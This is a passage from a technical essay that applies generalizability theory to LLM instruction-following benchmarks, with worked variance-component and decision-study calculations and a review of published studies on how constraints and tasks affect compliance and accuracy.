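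An evaluator planning another test needs to know the split, because the total variance alone does not determine how precise that test will be. If the next benchmark crossed 200 tasks with only ten constraints, the choice of tasks and constraints would give the average compliance rate a standard error of 5.6 percentage points under the first split, 2.7 under the second and 7.7 under the third.

IFEval is a little better than this worst case. Its constraint types recur across prompts, so an analysis could estimate how much the types differ from one another. But each prompt has its own task and wording, and Zhou and colleagues also varied the numbers within each type, so the analysis could not separate the effects of task, wording, the particular word limit and their interactions.

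An investigator can use crossed data to work out what a nested design would have shown, but cannot use nested data to separate the variance components that the design combines. In Brennan's invented writing test, all raters mark all essays, and the data give a person × rater component of 0.04 and a three-way residual of 0.12. If each essay prompt had its own raters, the data would give only the sum of the two, 0.16.

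### Crossings and repeats that separate the terms

To separate the effects of tasks and constraints, a study must pair each task with several constraints and each constraint with several tasks. If it pairs both "explain photosynthesis" and "write a short story" with a 100-word limit and with a ban on commas, the average scores for the four combinations show whether the story is harder, the ban is harder, or the ban is hard only in the story.

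To separate out the variance due to phrasing, a study needs at least two wordings of the same constraint on the same task. Specific wordings are nested in constraints because each one expresses a particular constraint. For example, "Do not go over 100 words" cannot express a ban on commas. A study can still cross constraints with types of wording, such as positive requests and prohibitions.

Each response needs more than one grader. If one grader marks the word limits and another marks the comma bans, a low score on comma bans could mean that the ban is hard to follow or that its grader is strict. Code-based benchmarks usually have this problem because each constraint has its own checking program. To separate a strict checker from a hard constraint, a second program, a judge model or a person has to score the same responses.

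Running each combination of factors several times separates real interactions from chance. With only one response per combination, the two can't be told apart, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes. Having a judge score the same response several times shows how much the judge's scoring varies. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, ran each scenario several times and had the judge score each conversation several times. Differences between runs accounted for 40–80% of the variance in the judge-scored measures. If each conversation had been scored only once, that share would have included the judge's inconsistency.

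If a design leaves out a repeat, the corresponding variance still affects the results. *CASMA Research Report 51* (2022), from a measurement centre at the University of Iowa, discusses effects that merge because a facet has only one condition, and notes that people who run performance tests often overlook them. A benchmark with one grader still has a grader facet. Its model component is actually σ²(m) + σ²(mg), so the grader's favouritism towards some models looks like a difference in ability.

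### A worked decision study

The consequences are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a crossed G study has produced the (invented) components in the first column below, and the evaluator wants to rank models. The residual of 0.120 belongs to the response, and for simplicity a grader adds no further noise of its own. Relative error is then

σ²(δ) = σ²(mt)/n′t + σ²(mc)/n′c + σ²(mf)/n′f + σ²(mg)/n′g + σ²(res)/(n′t n′c n′f)

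where each n′ is the number of tasks, constraints, phrasings or graders in the planned test. The variance between models is 0.010, and all three plans use ten constraints.

| | Component | 20 tasks, 1 phrasing, 1 grader | 200 tasks, 1 phrasing, 1 grader | 5 tasks, 4 phrasings, 2 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × task | 0.006 | 0.00030 | 0.00003 | 0.00120 |
| Model × constraint | 0.012 | 0.00120 | 0.00120 | 0.00120 |
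| Model × phrasing | 0.002 | 0.00200 | 0.00200 | 0.00050 |
| Model × grader | 0.004 | 0.00400 | 0.00400 | 0.00200 |
| Residual | 0.120 | 0.00060 | 0.00006 | 0.00060 |
| Relative error | | 0.00810 | 0.00729 | 0.00550 |
| Generalizability coefficient | | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Responses per model | | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |

The first plan gives 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0081) = 0.55. Using ten times as many tasks raises this only to 0.58, and an unlimited number would not raise it further, because tasks are not the main source of error. The residual is by far the largest component, but averaging over 200 responses reduces it to almost nothing. The grader and phrasing components are small, but averaging does not reduce them.

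The third plan allocates the original 200 responses differently and reaches 0.65. Most of the gain comes from the second grader, which alone would raise the first plan to 0.62. Spreading the responses over four phrasings with one grader would give 0.57, because having fewer tasks cancels much of the benefit. To pass 0.80, the evaluator could use 10 tasks, 20 constraints, five phrasings and six graders, which would require 1,000 responses per model and 6,000 gradings.

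The third plan's coefficient may be too high, because the residual may include a model × task × constraint interaction and the plan has only 50 combinations of task and constraint, each in four wordings. If 0.020 of the 0.120 were such an interaction, the coefficient would fall from 0.65 to 0.63. The first plan's coefficient would not change, because that plan has 200 combinations.

An evaluator who ran only the first plan would get a coefficient of 0.88 instead of 0.55. With one phrasing and one grader, the analysis cannot separate the model component from the two interactions merged with it, so it would estimate the variance between models as 0.010 + 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.016 and the error as 0.0021. The resulting coefficient is correct for a ranking under this wording and this grader, but far too high for any wider claim.

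Absolute scores are less reliable than relative ones. If tasks and constraints had the variance components in the first row of the table of splits, they would add 0.004 to the error of the first plan, and the dependability coefficient would be 0.45 even if phrasings and graders had no main effects.

The most precise layout for 200 responses cannot separate the sources of variance. If each of the 200 prompts had its own task, constraint and phrasing, every model interaction except the grader's would shrink by a factor of 200. The coefficient would be 0.68 with one grader and 0.79 with two. In Brennan's example, the coefficient similarly rises from 0.74 to 0.76 when each essay prompt gets its own pair of raters, because more raters take part overall. A benchmark meant only to rank models should therefore spread its prompts as widely as possible. Crossing is for finding out where the variance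 comes from, which an evaluator must know before calculating figures like these.

### Cheaper incomplete designs

A fully crossed design with 20 tasks, 20 constraints, five phrasings, three runs and three graders requires 6,000 responses and 18,000 gradings for each model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends a small crossed pilot instead, to find out which facets matter before spending more on them. On a safety benchmark, a design with three prompts and three judges cut the projected standard error by 49% compared with the usual single-prompt, single-judge test, at nine times the cost. The full crossing cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

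Testing a balanced sample of the combinations also reduces the number of runs needed. Purpura and colleagues combined 21 constraints with four writing tasks and eight products, in lists of up to 20 constraints, and generated 765,472 prompts. They then drew 4,000 so that each constraint appeared about equally often with each task, each product and each list length. This sample can separate the effects of constraints and tasks on average, although it omits most specific combinations. However, the benchmark has only one prompt template and one grader per constraint, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of phrasing or grader.

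A fractional factorial design also omits combinations, but chooses them so that a few selected effects can still be estimated. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) studied whether coding agents obey an instruction in a project's settings file. It varied the file's size, the instruction's position, the arrangement of the files and the presence of a contradictory instruction. Testing every combination would have required 120 conditions, so the study tested only the four main effects and three of the interactions. This works if the omitted interactions are small, because a large one would distort the estimates of the tested effects.

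Some benchmarks cross only some of the factors they vary. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) keeps the task description the same while it changes the number of instructions, so a fall in compliance from two instructions to ten cannot be due to harder tasks. IFEval does not hold the task fixed. Holding it fixed takes no extra work, but it does not isolate the effects of phrasing or graders.

Graders and runs are the easiest facets to sample only in part. If a program grades every response and a person grades a random tenth, the overlap is enough to estimate how far the two disagree. Running a random quarter of the prompts a second time gives an estimate of chance variation that applies to the rest.

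### The closest published design

No published study appears to cross tasks, constraints, phrasings and graders on an instruction-following benchmark and estimate the variance components. The closest preprints each omit at least one of these four factors, though a complete study may exist in a journal or in a company's internal work.

*GIM* (2026) tested models on a common set of prompts, with repeated runs and five judges. For the same model and prompt, the average spread in scores was 0.080 between judges and 0.097 between runs. But each prompt has its own task, requirements and wording, so these vary together as a single facet. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, crossed lesson transcripts, rubric items, 16 language models and several prompts, and fitted a full generalizability model. But their models were rating school lessons, so the study concerns models as graders.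 Two other studies vary only the judge's side. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) rewords and reorders the judge's instructions, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) estimates variance components for the phrasing of a judge's prompt.

The closest design is in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which combines 100 short factual requests with each of three constraints: an exact number of words, a keyword used exactly once, and a length of 8 to 12 words. Each constraint has at least three wordings, including a positive request ("Answer using exactly eight words"), a prohibition ("Do not use more or fewer than eight words") and an instruction to avoid anything else. In the comparison across all three constraints, six models each answered every combination three times, giving 16,200 responses.

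The design does not include the grader as a facet. One program checks each constraint, so a fault in that program could make the constraint seem hard. This problem appears in an additional test with JSON output, where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% under all three wordings. Most failures in the test were outputs that the program could not parse. The models may have added text that would break a user's software, or a common wrapper that most software would strip. Running a second, more lenient parser on the same responses would have distinguished these two cases.

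### Estimating the components

Zhan and colleagues compare compliance rates between wordings and do not estimate variance components, but the rates they publish for each model, constraint and wording are enough for a rough calculation. Analysis of variance starts from the mean squares, which measure the observed spread at each level, and subtracts the part due to lower-level variation. For a table of models, constraints and wordings, two of the formulas are

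σ²(mc) = [MS(mc) − MS(mcf)] / n_f

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mc) − MS(mf) + MS(mcf)] / (n_c n_f)

With six models, three constraints and three types of wording, MS(mc) is 0.0641 and MS(mcf) is 0.0141, so the model × constraint component is (0.0641 − 0.0141) / 3 = 0.017. The other components follow in the same way:

| Component | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.013 |
| Constraint | 0.059 |
| Wording type | 0.011 |
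| Model × constraint | 0.017 |
| Model × wording type | −0.002 |
| Constraint × wording type | 0.002 |
| Model × constraint × wording type, with residual | 0.014 |

Each rate is an average over 100 tasks and three runs, so tasks and chance contribute little, at most 0.0025 of the last component.

Models vary less in their overall compliance (variance 0.013) than in their reactions to particular constraints (0.017). A benchmark that used one of these constraints in one wording would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.30 over other constraints and wordings. With all nine combinations of constraint and wording, the coefficient is 0.65. Task and grader error would lower both coefficients.

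The estimate of the model × wording component is negative, which a true variance cannot be. The method works by subtraction, and sampling error can make the subtracted part larger than the whole. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does. Together with the large three-way component, the zero shows that models react to particular wordings of particular constraints, and that no type of wording consistently suits one model and handicaps another. When the avoidance wording replaced the positive one, Claude Haiku's compliance with the exact word count fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, but its compliance with the keyword constraint hardly changed (78.7% to 77.7%). For GPT-4o mini, the same change cut keyword compliance from 70.3% to 9.3%. A study would therefore lose little by treating phrasings as nested in constraints.

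Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead searches for the non-negative variances that make the observed data most probable after allowing for the average level. When every combination has the same number of scores and no estimate would be negative, REML and analysis of variance give the same answers. REML's advantage is that it can handle missing scores, whether the design left them out or an output was unreadable. In the simulated ratings of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

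Neither method can make up for a facet with few levels. Suppose the levels have normally distributed effects and the study measures each one perfectly, which is the most favourable case. The 95% interval for the variance then depends only on the number of levels:

| Levels in the study | Lower limit (× estimate) | Upper limit (× estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
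| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |

The constraint component of 0.059 above is estimated from three constraints, and its interval runs from 0.016 to 2.3. The upper limit is impossible, because the variance of a set of pass rates cannot exceed 0.25. More runs or more tasks would not narrow the interval.

Interactions with the model can be estimated more precisely, because every pairing contributes data. Eight models and ten constraints provide 63 degrees of freedom for the model × constraint component, and its interval in the same ideal case runs from 0.73 to 1.47 times the estimate. This precision helps when ranking models, because relative error includes these interactions but not the main effects of constraints, phrasings and graders. Claims about absolute compliance levels need many more constraints than most crossed studies can include.

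### A sample of constraints or a fixed list

These calculations all treat constraints as a random sample from a larger universe. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, discuss whether to do the same with the eight scales, such as spelling and organization, that two raters used to mark school essays. One reason to regard the scales as a sample is that another group of experts might have written different ones.

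Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the object of measurement from the error to the universe score. With ten fixed constraints, the variance between models in the worked example becomes

σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/10 = 0.010 + 0.0012 = 0.0112

and relative error falls by the same 0.0012. The first plan's coefficient rises from 0.55 to 0.62 and the third plan's from 0.65 to 0.72, without a single new response.

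The higher figures are right for some users. A company whose software needs every reply in JSON, under 200 words and without links has a fixed list of three constraints, so it does not need to know how a model handles others, such as writing in rhyming couplets. It may also want a separate result for each constraint rather than an average. Huebner and colleagues also describe a multivariate analysis that estimates separate components for each level of the fixed facet and the correlations between them. For the company, this would show whether the models that are best at JSON are also best at keeping to the word limit.

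A benchmark that claims to measure instruction following in general needs the random version, because its users will write constraints that are not on the list. A model's rank can depend heavily on which constraints are chosen. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against the habits models acquire in training, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked 15th on it, compared with 5th on IFEval. The designers picked those instructions to be unusual, so the drop is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary samples of constraints.

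No benchmark has a strictly random sample of constraints, because no catalogue of all constraints exists to draw from. Authors choose constraints that are easy to check, hard to satisfy, or common in their own work. The random model then gives the error for constraints resembling those chosen, and evaluators have to judge how closely these match what users ask for. A reasonable compromise is to fix the broad families, such as length, format and keywords, and sample several constraints within each. The evaluator can then report each family separately and still estimate how much the results depend on the particular constraints.

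### The smallest design that would do it

To separate every variance term, a study needs at least two tasks, two constraints, two phrasings, two graders and two runs, all crossed, which comes to 16 responses and 32 gradings per model. A study of this minimum size is too small to be useful, because the confidence interval for a variance estimated from two levels runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate.

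A useful study could cross eight models, ten tasks, ten constraints and four phrasings of each constraint, with three graders scoring every response. One response to each prompt makes 400 per model and 3,200 in all. A second response to a random quarter of the prompts adds 800 and separates chance variation from the highest-order interaction. The total is 4,000 responses and 12,000 gradings. Zhan and colleagues' comparison across three constraints used 16,200 responses, about four times as many. This design needs fewer mainly because it uses ten tasks instead of 100, which leaves room for seven more constraints.

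In a crossed design, every constraint has to make sense with every task. Word limits, banned letters, bullet points and JSON can go with almost any request, but "suggest only vegetarian dishes" makes no sense with a question about photosynthesis. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that meeting a constraint on substance, or judging whether it was met, requires understanding the text. Such a constraint is partly a task, so crossing constraints with tasks cannot separate the two. The results of this study would therefore apply only to constraints on form.

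Two people should agree that the four phrasings of a constraint mean the same thing before any model is tested on them. Some phrasings should put the limit at the start of the prompt and others at the end, since users do both. The study could have a checking program and two judge models from different companies each grade all 4,000 responses. A person should also grade a few hundred, because the variance components won't reveal a mistake that all three graders share.

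The evaluator would fit the model by REML, with phrasings nested in constraints, and report an interval for every variance component. The components for the three graders' overall severity would be too imprecise to use, so reporting each grader's average directly would be better. The model × grader component, with 14 degrees of freedom, would have an interval from about half to two and a half times the estimate. That is narrow enough to tell whether adding a second grader would improve the ranking more than adding ten constraints.

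## How constraints and tasks affect each other

Separate scores for content and constraints are easiest to interpret if the two kinds of failure have separate causes. In that case, a word limit would not affect whether a model answers a science question correctly, and a harder question would not affect whether it keeps to the limit. Researchers can test this by changing the constraint and measuring correctness, or by changing the task and measuring compliance.

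Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly without a word limit and 80% of the same questions correctly with one, and every response keeps to the limit. The model has made no compliance errors, but its accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points. The drop comes from combining the questions with the limit, so part of the variance in the scores can't be attributed to either one alone.

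### Constraints the model had already met

A drop in accuracy is unsurprising if the constraint is hard to satisfy. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, therefore used constraints that the model's own earlier answer already satisfied. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model attempts each task without constraints, and the researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
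2. They derive five constraints from each successful response, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. A long answer might yield "write at least 18 full sentences".
3. They add the five constraints to the original prompt in random order, and the model tries again.
4. They check only whether the new response solves the task.

Scripts extracted the length and keyword constraints, and a language model wrote the other three. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 matched the response they came from.

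The resulting measure, SustainScore, is the expected success rate on the second attempt:

SustainScore = E[ Jₓ(M(x ⊕ C)) ], with x drawn from X_succ and C from Gen(M(x))

M(x) is the model's response to task x, and X_succ is the set of tasks the model solved without constraints. Gen(M(x)) produces the constraints C from the successful response, and x ⊕ C is the task with those constraints added. Jₓ is 1 if the response solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. If a model solves 80 tasks without constraints and solves 72 of those again with constraints, its SustainScore is 90%.

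Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 coding tasks. The table shows six of the models, with their instruction-level accuracy on IFEval for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Model | IFEval | SustainScore: mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
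| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of IFEval's constraints, but under constraints it solved only half of the coding problems it had solved without them. A high compliance score therefore does not guarantee that a model can still do the task under constraints. In another test, eight models had to include between one and 16 required keywords while solving mathematics problems. On average, they satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without them.

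Some of the failures were reasoning errors. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has four fewer than Bo, and Rani has ten more than Monic, and the task is to find the total. With constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46 but gave their sum as 86 instead of 122.

In other failures, the solution was correct but didn't meet the task's output requirements. One coding task asked for a function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, with a constraint that a function or variable name include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct logic but named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`, so a test that calls the original name would fail. The model could have met both requirements by putting "close" in a variable name. Since the task explicitly required the function name, this is arguably a compliance error that the scoring recorded as a task failure.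 SustainScore therefore combines lost ability to solve the task with failures to follow the task's own output requirements.

### Lucky successes

A model may also fail the second attempt because it was lucky on the first. The same problem affects the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. Suppose a model reliably solves 50 of 100 problems, and solves each of the other 50 under only 60% of equivalent wordings. On the first attempt it solves 50 + 30 = 80. If researchers keep only those 80 and reword them, it solves 50 + 18 = 68, a loss of 15% even though the new wording is no harder. If they reword all 100 problems, its expected accuracy is still 80%, because it now solves some that it missed the first time.

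Qi and colleagues ran a control that shows how large this effect might be. They lengthened the mathematics problems to match the constrained prompts, without adding any requirements, and tested six models on the problems each had solved:

| Model | Solved again after longer paraphrase (%) | Solved again with constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 |
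| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 |

Scores drop by an average of 5.4 points with the paraphrase, about half the 10.6-point drop with constraints, although they call the paraphrase drop negligible. Rewording, the extra length or selecting on one success can explain that half. Only the remaining five points or so are evidence that the constraints themselves interfered.

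The paraphrase control covered only mathematics, and the losses were larger on other tasks. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 45.1% of the multi-hop questions before constraints were added, so its successes probably included many borderline ones. Adding one constraint to these questions also reduced performance almost as much as adding five. Among the 15 smaller models, the average SustainScore was 70% to 77% with one constraint, depending on its type, and 68% with all five. If each constraint interfered separately, five should have reduced performance much more than one. The code results look more like real interference, with scores of 70% to 87% for one constraint and 64% for five.

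Comparing accuracy on every task, including those the model failed at first, avoids the selection problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) did this with small models and a required JSON structure. It compared requesting the structure in the prompt with using software that blocked any other output. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Because enforcement guaranteed compliance, the lost accuracy must come from the format's effect on the content. The structure had room only for an answer, which may have kept the models from writing out their working. Arithmetic and object tracking had the clearest losses, which fits this explanation.

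*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) also compared accuracy with and without constraints, using 15 of IFEval's constraint types and three models. With a formatting constraint, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single arithmetic problems. Accuracy on factual trivia hardly changed.

The scoring may explain part of this pattern. If a multiple-choice reply does not state its answer in a standard phrase, the program takes the first capital letter from A to D. Two of the 15 constraints require all capitals or all lower case, which could make the program pick the wrong letter or find none. The trivia scoring ignores case, so it avoids this problem. The larger drop in the abstract, from 93% to 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini, is between one arithmetic problem without a constraint and three problems with a constraint. Because the number of problems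 also changed, the drop does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

### Harder tasks and compliance

Mittal also tested how the task affects compliance by adding a second task to IFEval prompts. The three models complied 86% to 89% of the time on the original prompts and 67% to 72% of the time when five arithmetic problems were added. Compliance fell most for the constraint on how a response must end. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with that constraint fell by 50 points when the prompt included one arithmetic problem. Compliance with bans on particular words barely changed.

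Mittal compares these failures to people forgetting an intention while they are busy, but the added task also makes the prompt ambiguous. If a user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds "please also complete the following" before an arithmetic problem, a model may end the essay correctly and put the arithmetic after it. The checker examines the end of the whole response, so it records a failure. Compliance rose to 90–100% when the prompt highlighted the constraint and repeated a reminder at the end. Those prompts also dropped the original writing task, which removed the ambiguity, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the reminder.

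A cleaner test keeps a single task and makes it harder. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions from five sources, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each question came with one of six constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Average compliance was 15.6% in the reasoning, compared with 57.3% when the same constraints applied to an explanation in the visible response. No model's reasoning ever met the requirement to use JSON or the requirement to use only capital letters.

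The models generally complied less in their reasoning on sources where they were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and compliance across the five sources was positive for every model and averaged 0.78. However, each correlation is based on only five points, so it must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the six did. All six models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

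Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could itself lower compliance. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a comma, a ten-sentence response will comply with a ban on commas 90% of the time, and a 20-sentence response 82% of the time. Kwon and colleagues adjusted for reasoning length and found that the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B, but hardly changed for three of the other models. Length seems to explain much of the correlation for some models but little for others.

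Kwon and colleagues also trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of reasoning that met the constraints. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting on training data that differed from the test questions, so compliance itself may not have caused the drop.

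In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with reasoning mode on and off to see whether extra reasoning changes compliance when the task stays the same. Each model's weights and prompts were the same in both modes, and only the final answers counted. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of fully compliant responses by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

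The effect depended on the constraint. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for five constraint types that require planning, such as reaching a word count or including a certain number of placeholders. It fell by 8.5 points for nine types that require precision throughout the answer or at an exact place, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. This drop was about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths, so changes in answer length probably caused most of it.

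Senthil Kumar chose the groups after seeing the results and put constraints in the precision group because compliance with them had fallen, so that group's average was bound to be negative. A test on four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family was stronger because the groups were already fixed. Compliance rose by 11 to 20 points for planning constraints and fell by 5 to 10 points for precision constraints. If hard tasks prompt more reasoning, they may therefore help a model meet some constraints and make others harder to meet. In the univariate model of the previous section, this would be a task × constraint interaction.

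### More instructions in one prompt

Researchers also increase difficulty by adding instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve constraints per prompt, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. The average pass rate for an individual constraint followed a simple formula:

pass rate with k constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

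The rate falls from 72% to 41% with eight constraints. The constraints in longer lists were no harder individually, so the drop must come from combining them.

Only 5.7% of responses met all eight constraints. If every model had passed each constraint independently with a probability of 41%, the figure would be 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. Much of the difference probably comes from pooling strong and weak models. GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of all constraints and Kimi K2.6 met 15.5%, so a few models account for most of the complete successes. Within a model, failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between two constraints.

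The pass rate could be falling because the model loses track of long lists of constraints, or because the combined task is harder. *Instruction Capacity* argues that most experiments of this kind cannot separate the two explanations, because all the constraints apply to one text and each new one restricts how the model can satisfy the others. It cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when this was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when it had to follow five other style rules as well.

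To remove this dependence, the study used a text of random words and rules that each replace one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone". Each rule applies to a different word, and no replacement word appears in the original text or in another rule, so adding a rule does not change what the others require. A program can check every replacement, so one response yields many separate pass/fail results.

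GPT-4o mini attempted 642,430 such replacements across 2,958 prompts. It could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. When the rules covered every word in the text, that limit fell to 18 or 19. This is good evidence that adding rules can reduce compliance even when the rules don't conflict. But the design removes the meaningful task, so it cannot show how the same number of rules would affect an explanation of photosynthesis.

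*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar et al., 2025) took the opposite approach and made each instruction depend on the one before. A model might have to find the next perfect square after a number, convert the result to Roman numerals, then shift each letter back by one. The instructions were pieces of code that the model had to work through without running them. The paper combined five instruction counts, from 3 to 15, with three target output lengths to make 15 benchmarks. Accuracy fell as the instruction count or the output length increased. On the hardest benchmark, almost every model scored 0%, and the best scored 28%.

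Independent errors could produce such a collapse even if the instructions did not interfere with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out individual instructions correctly a little over 65% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would complete 15 in a row only 0.2% of the time, so we would expect it to score zero on 99 prompts. Under the same assumption, the best model's score of 28% corresponds to about 92% accuracy per instruction. Each instruction is also a calculation, so the number of instructions measures task difficulty as much as compliance load.

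Missing answers became more common with more instructions but hardly changed with output length, whereas accuracy fell as either increased. Most of GPT-OSS-120B's errors came from breaking the output format, while Qwen3-235B usually kept to the format but gave wrong answers.

### Analysing both scores together

One change to a prompt can affect correctness and compliance differently. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) shortened prompts in stages and scored the two separately. Semantic accuracy generally improved as prompts got longer. Compliance was high at about two words and about 135 words, and lowest at about 27. An evaluator has to analyse the two scores together to see how they are related.

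Multivariate generalizability theory does this by giving each response a correctness score (A) and a compliance score (C). It treats the two scores as levels of a fixed facet, because the evaluator is interested in these two and not in a sample of possible scores. Each has its own version of the univariate model:

X_A = μ_A + m_A + i_A + e_A

X_C = μ_C + m_C + i_C + e_C

Here m is the effect of the model, i the effect of the item, and e the residual. For each source, the analysis estimates the variance of both scores and their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. For models, these form the matrix

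Σ(m) = [ σ²_A(m)  σ_AC(m) ; σ_AC(m)  σ²_C(m) ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. There are similar matrices for items and the residual.

The invented table from the first section can serve as an example. It gave the number of responses out of ten that met the constraint. Suppose the evaluator has also counted the responses with correct or adequate content. Each cell below shows the number correct, then the number compliant:

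| | Ice rink history, with a title | Packing list, exactly 5 bullets | Photosynthesis, at most 100 words | Short story, no commas | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 / 9 | 5 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 8 |
| Model B | 6 / 8 | 9 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 10 / 3 | 8 / 6 |
| Model C | 1 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Mean | 4 / 8 | 6 / 7 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 4 | 6 / 6 |

The calculation uses mean products (MP) in the same way that the univariate analysis uses mean squares. Instead of squaring each deviation, it multiplies the deviation in correctness by the deviation in compliance. The mean products are 8 for models, −8 for items and −1.33 for the residual, so

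σ_AC(m) = [MP(m) − MP(res)] / n_i = (8 + 1.33) / 4 = 2.33

σ_AC(i) = [MP(i) − MP(res)] / n_m = (−8 + 1.33) / 3 = −2.22

Dividing each covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives a correlation:

| Source | Correctness variance | Compliance variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.67 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 0.65 |
| Item | 2.22 | 2.67 | −2.22 | −0.91 |
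| Residual | 1.33 | 2.00 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

Across all 12 cells, the ordinary correlation between correctness and compliance is −0.23, which suggests that they are only weakly related. Separate estimates for models and items show that more accurate models tend to be more compliant, while items with easier content have harder constraints. The negative residual means that when a model is more accurate on an item than expected from its average and the item's, it tends to be less compliant than expected.

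The model correlation of 0.65 is an estimate for universe scores, which exclude measurement error. The three models' observed averages correlate at only 0.50. Huebner and colleagues applied the same correction to the writing scales in their study of school essays. Organization and sentence construction correlated at 1.00, so the two scales ranked the pupils in the same order, while spelling and audience awareness correlated at 0.58. If correctness and compliance correlated at 1.00 across models, a separate compliance score would add nothing to the ranking.

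Published results suggest that the correlation is high but below 1. Across the 21 models that Qi and colleagues tested, IFEval accuracy correlates with average accuracy on the unconstrained tasks at 0.85, or 0.74 without the smallest model. These figures are not corrected for measurement error. They are also compatible with constraints lowering accuracy, because a stronger model can do better on both scores even if adding a constraint makes every model less accurate.

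The covariances also affect the precision of combined scores. With the four items above, the equally weighted average of correctness and compliance has a generalizability coefficient of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for correctness alone and 0.88 for compliance alone. The average is more reliable because the residual errors partly cancel. It would rank these models very consistently, but it would not show that one score tends to fall when the other rises.

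### Covariance and cause

In the example, the strong negative correlation between items comes from how tasks and constraints happen to be paired, not from tasks affecting constraints. The ice rink question combines an obscure fact with an easy constraint, and the short story combines undemanding content with a hard one. Crossing tasks with constraints would remove this coincidence and give each its own covariance matrix. The task matrix would show whether compliance is lower on tasks that models often get wrong, and the constraint matrix would show whether models give more wrong answers under constraints they often break.

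The crossed study also needs prompts with no constraint. If every constraint lowered accuracy by ten points, the constraint component for correctness would be zero because all the constraints would have the same effect. The ten-point loss would only lower the grand mean. Prompts without constraints have no compliance score, so the evaluator has to compare their accuracy with that of the constrained prompts in a separate analysis.

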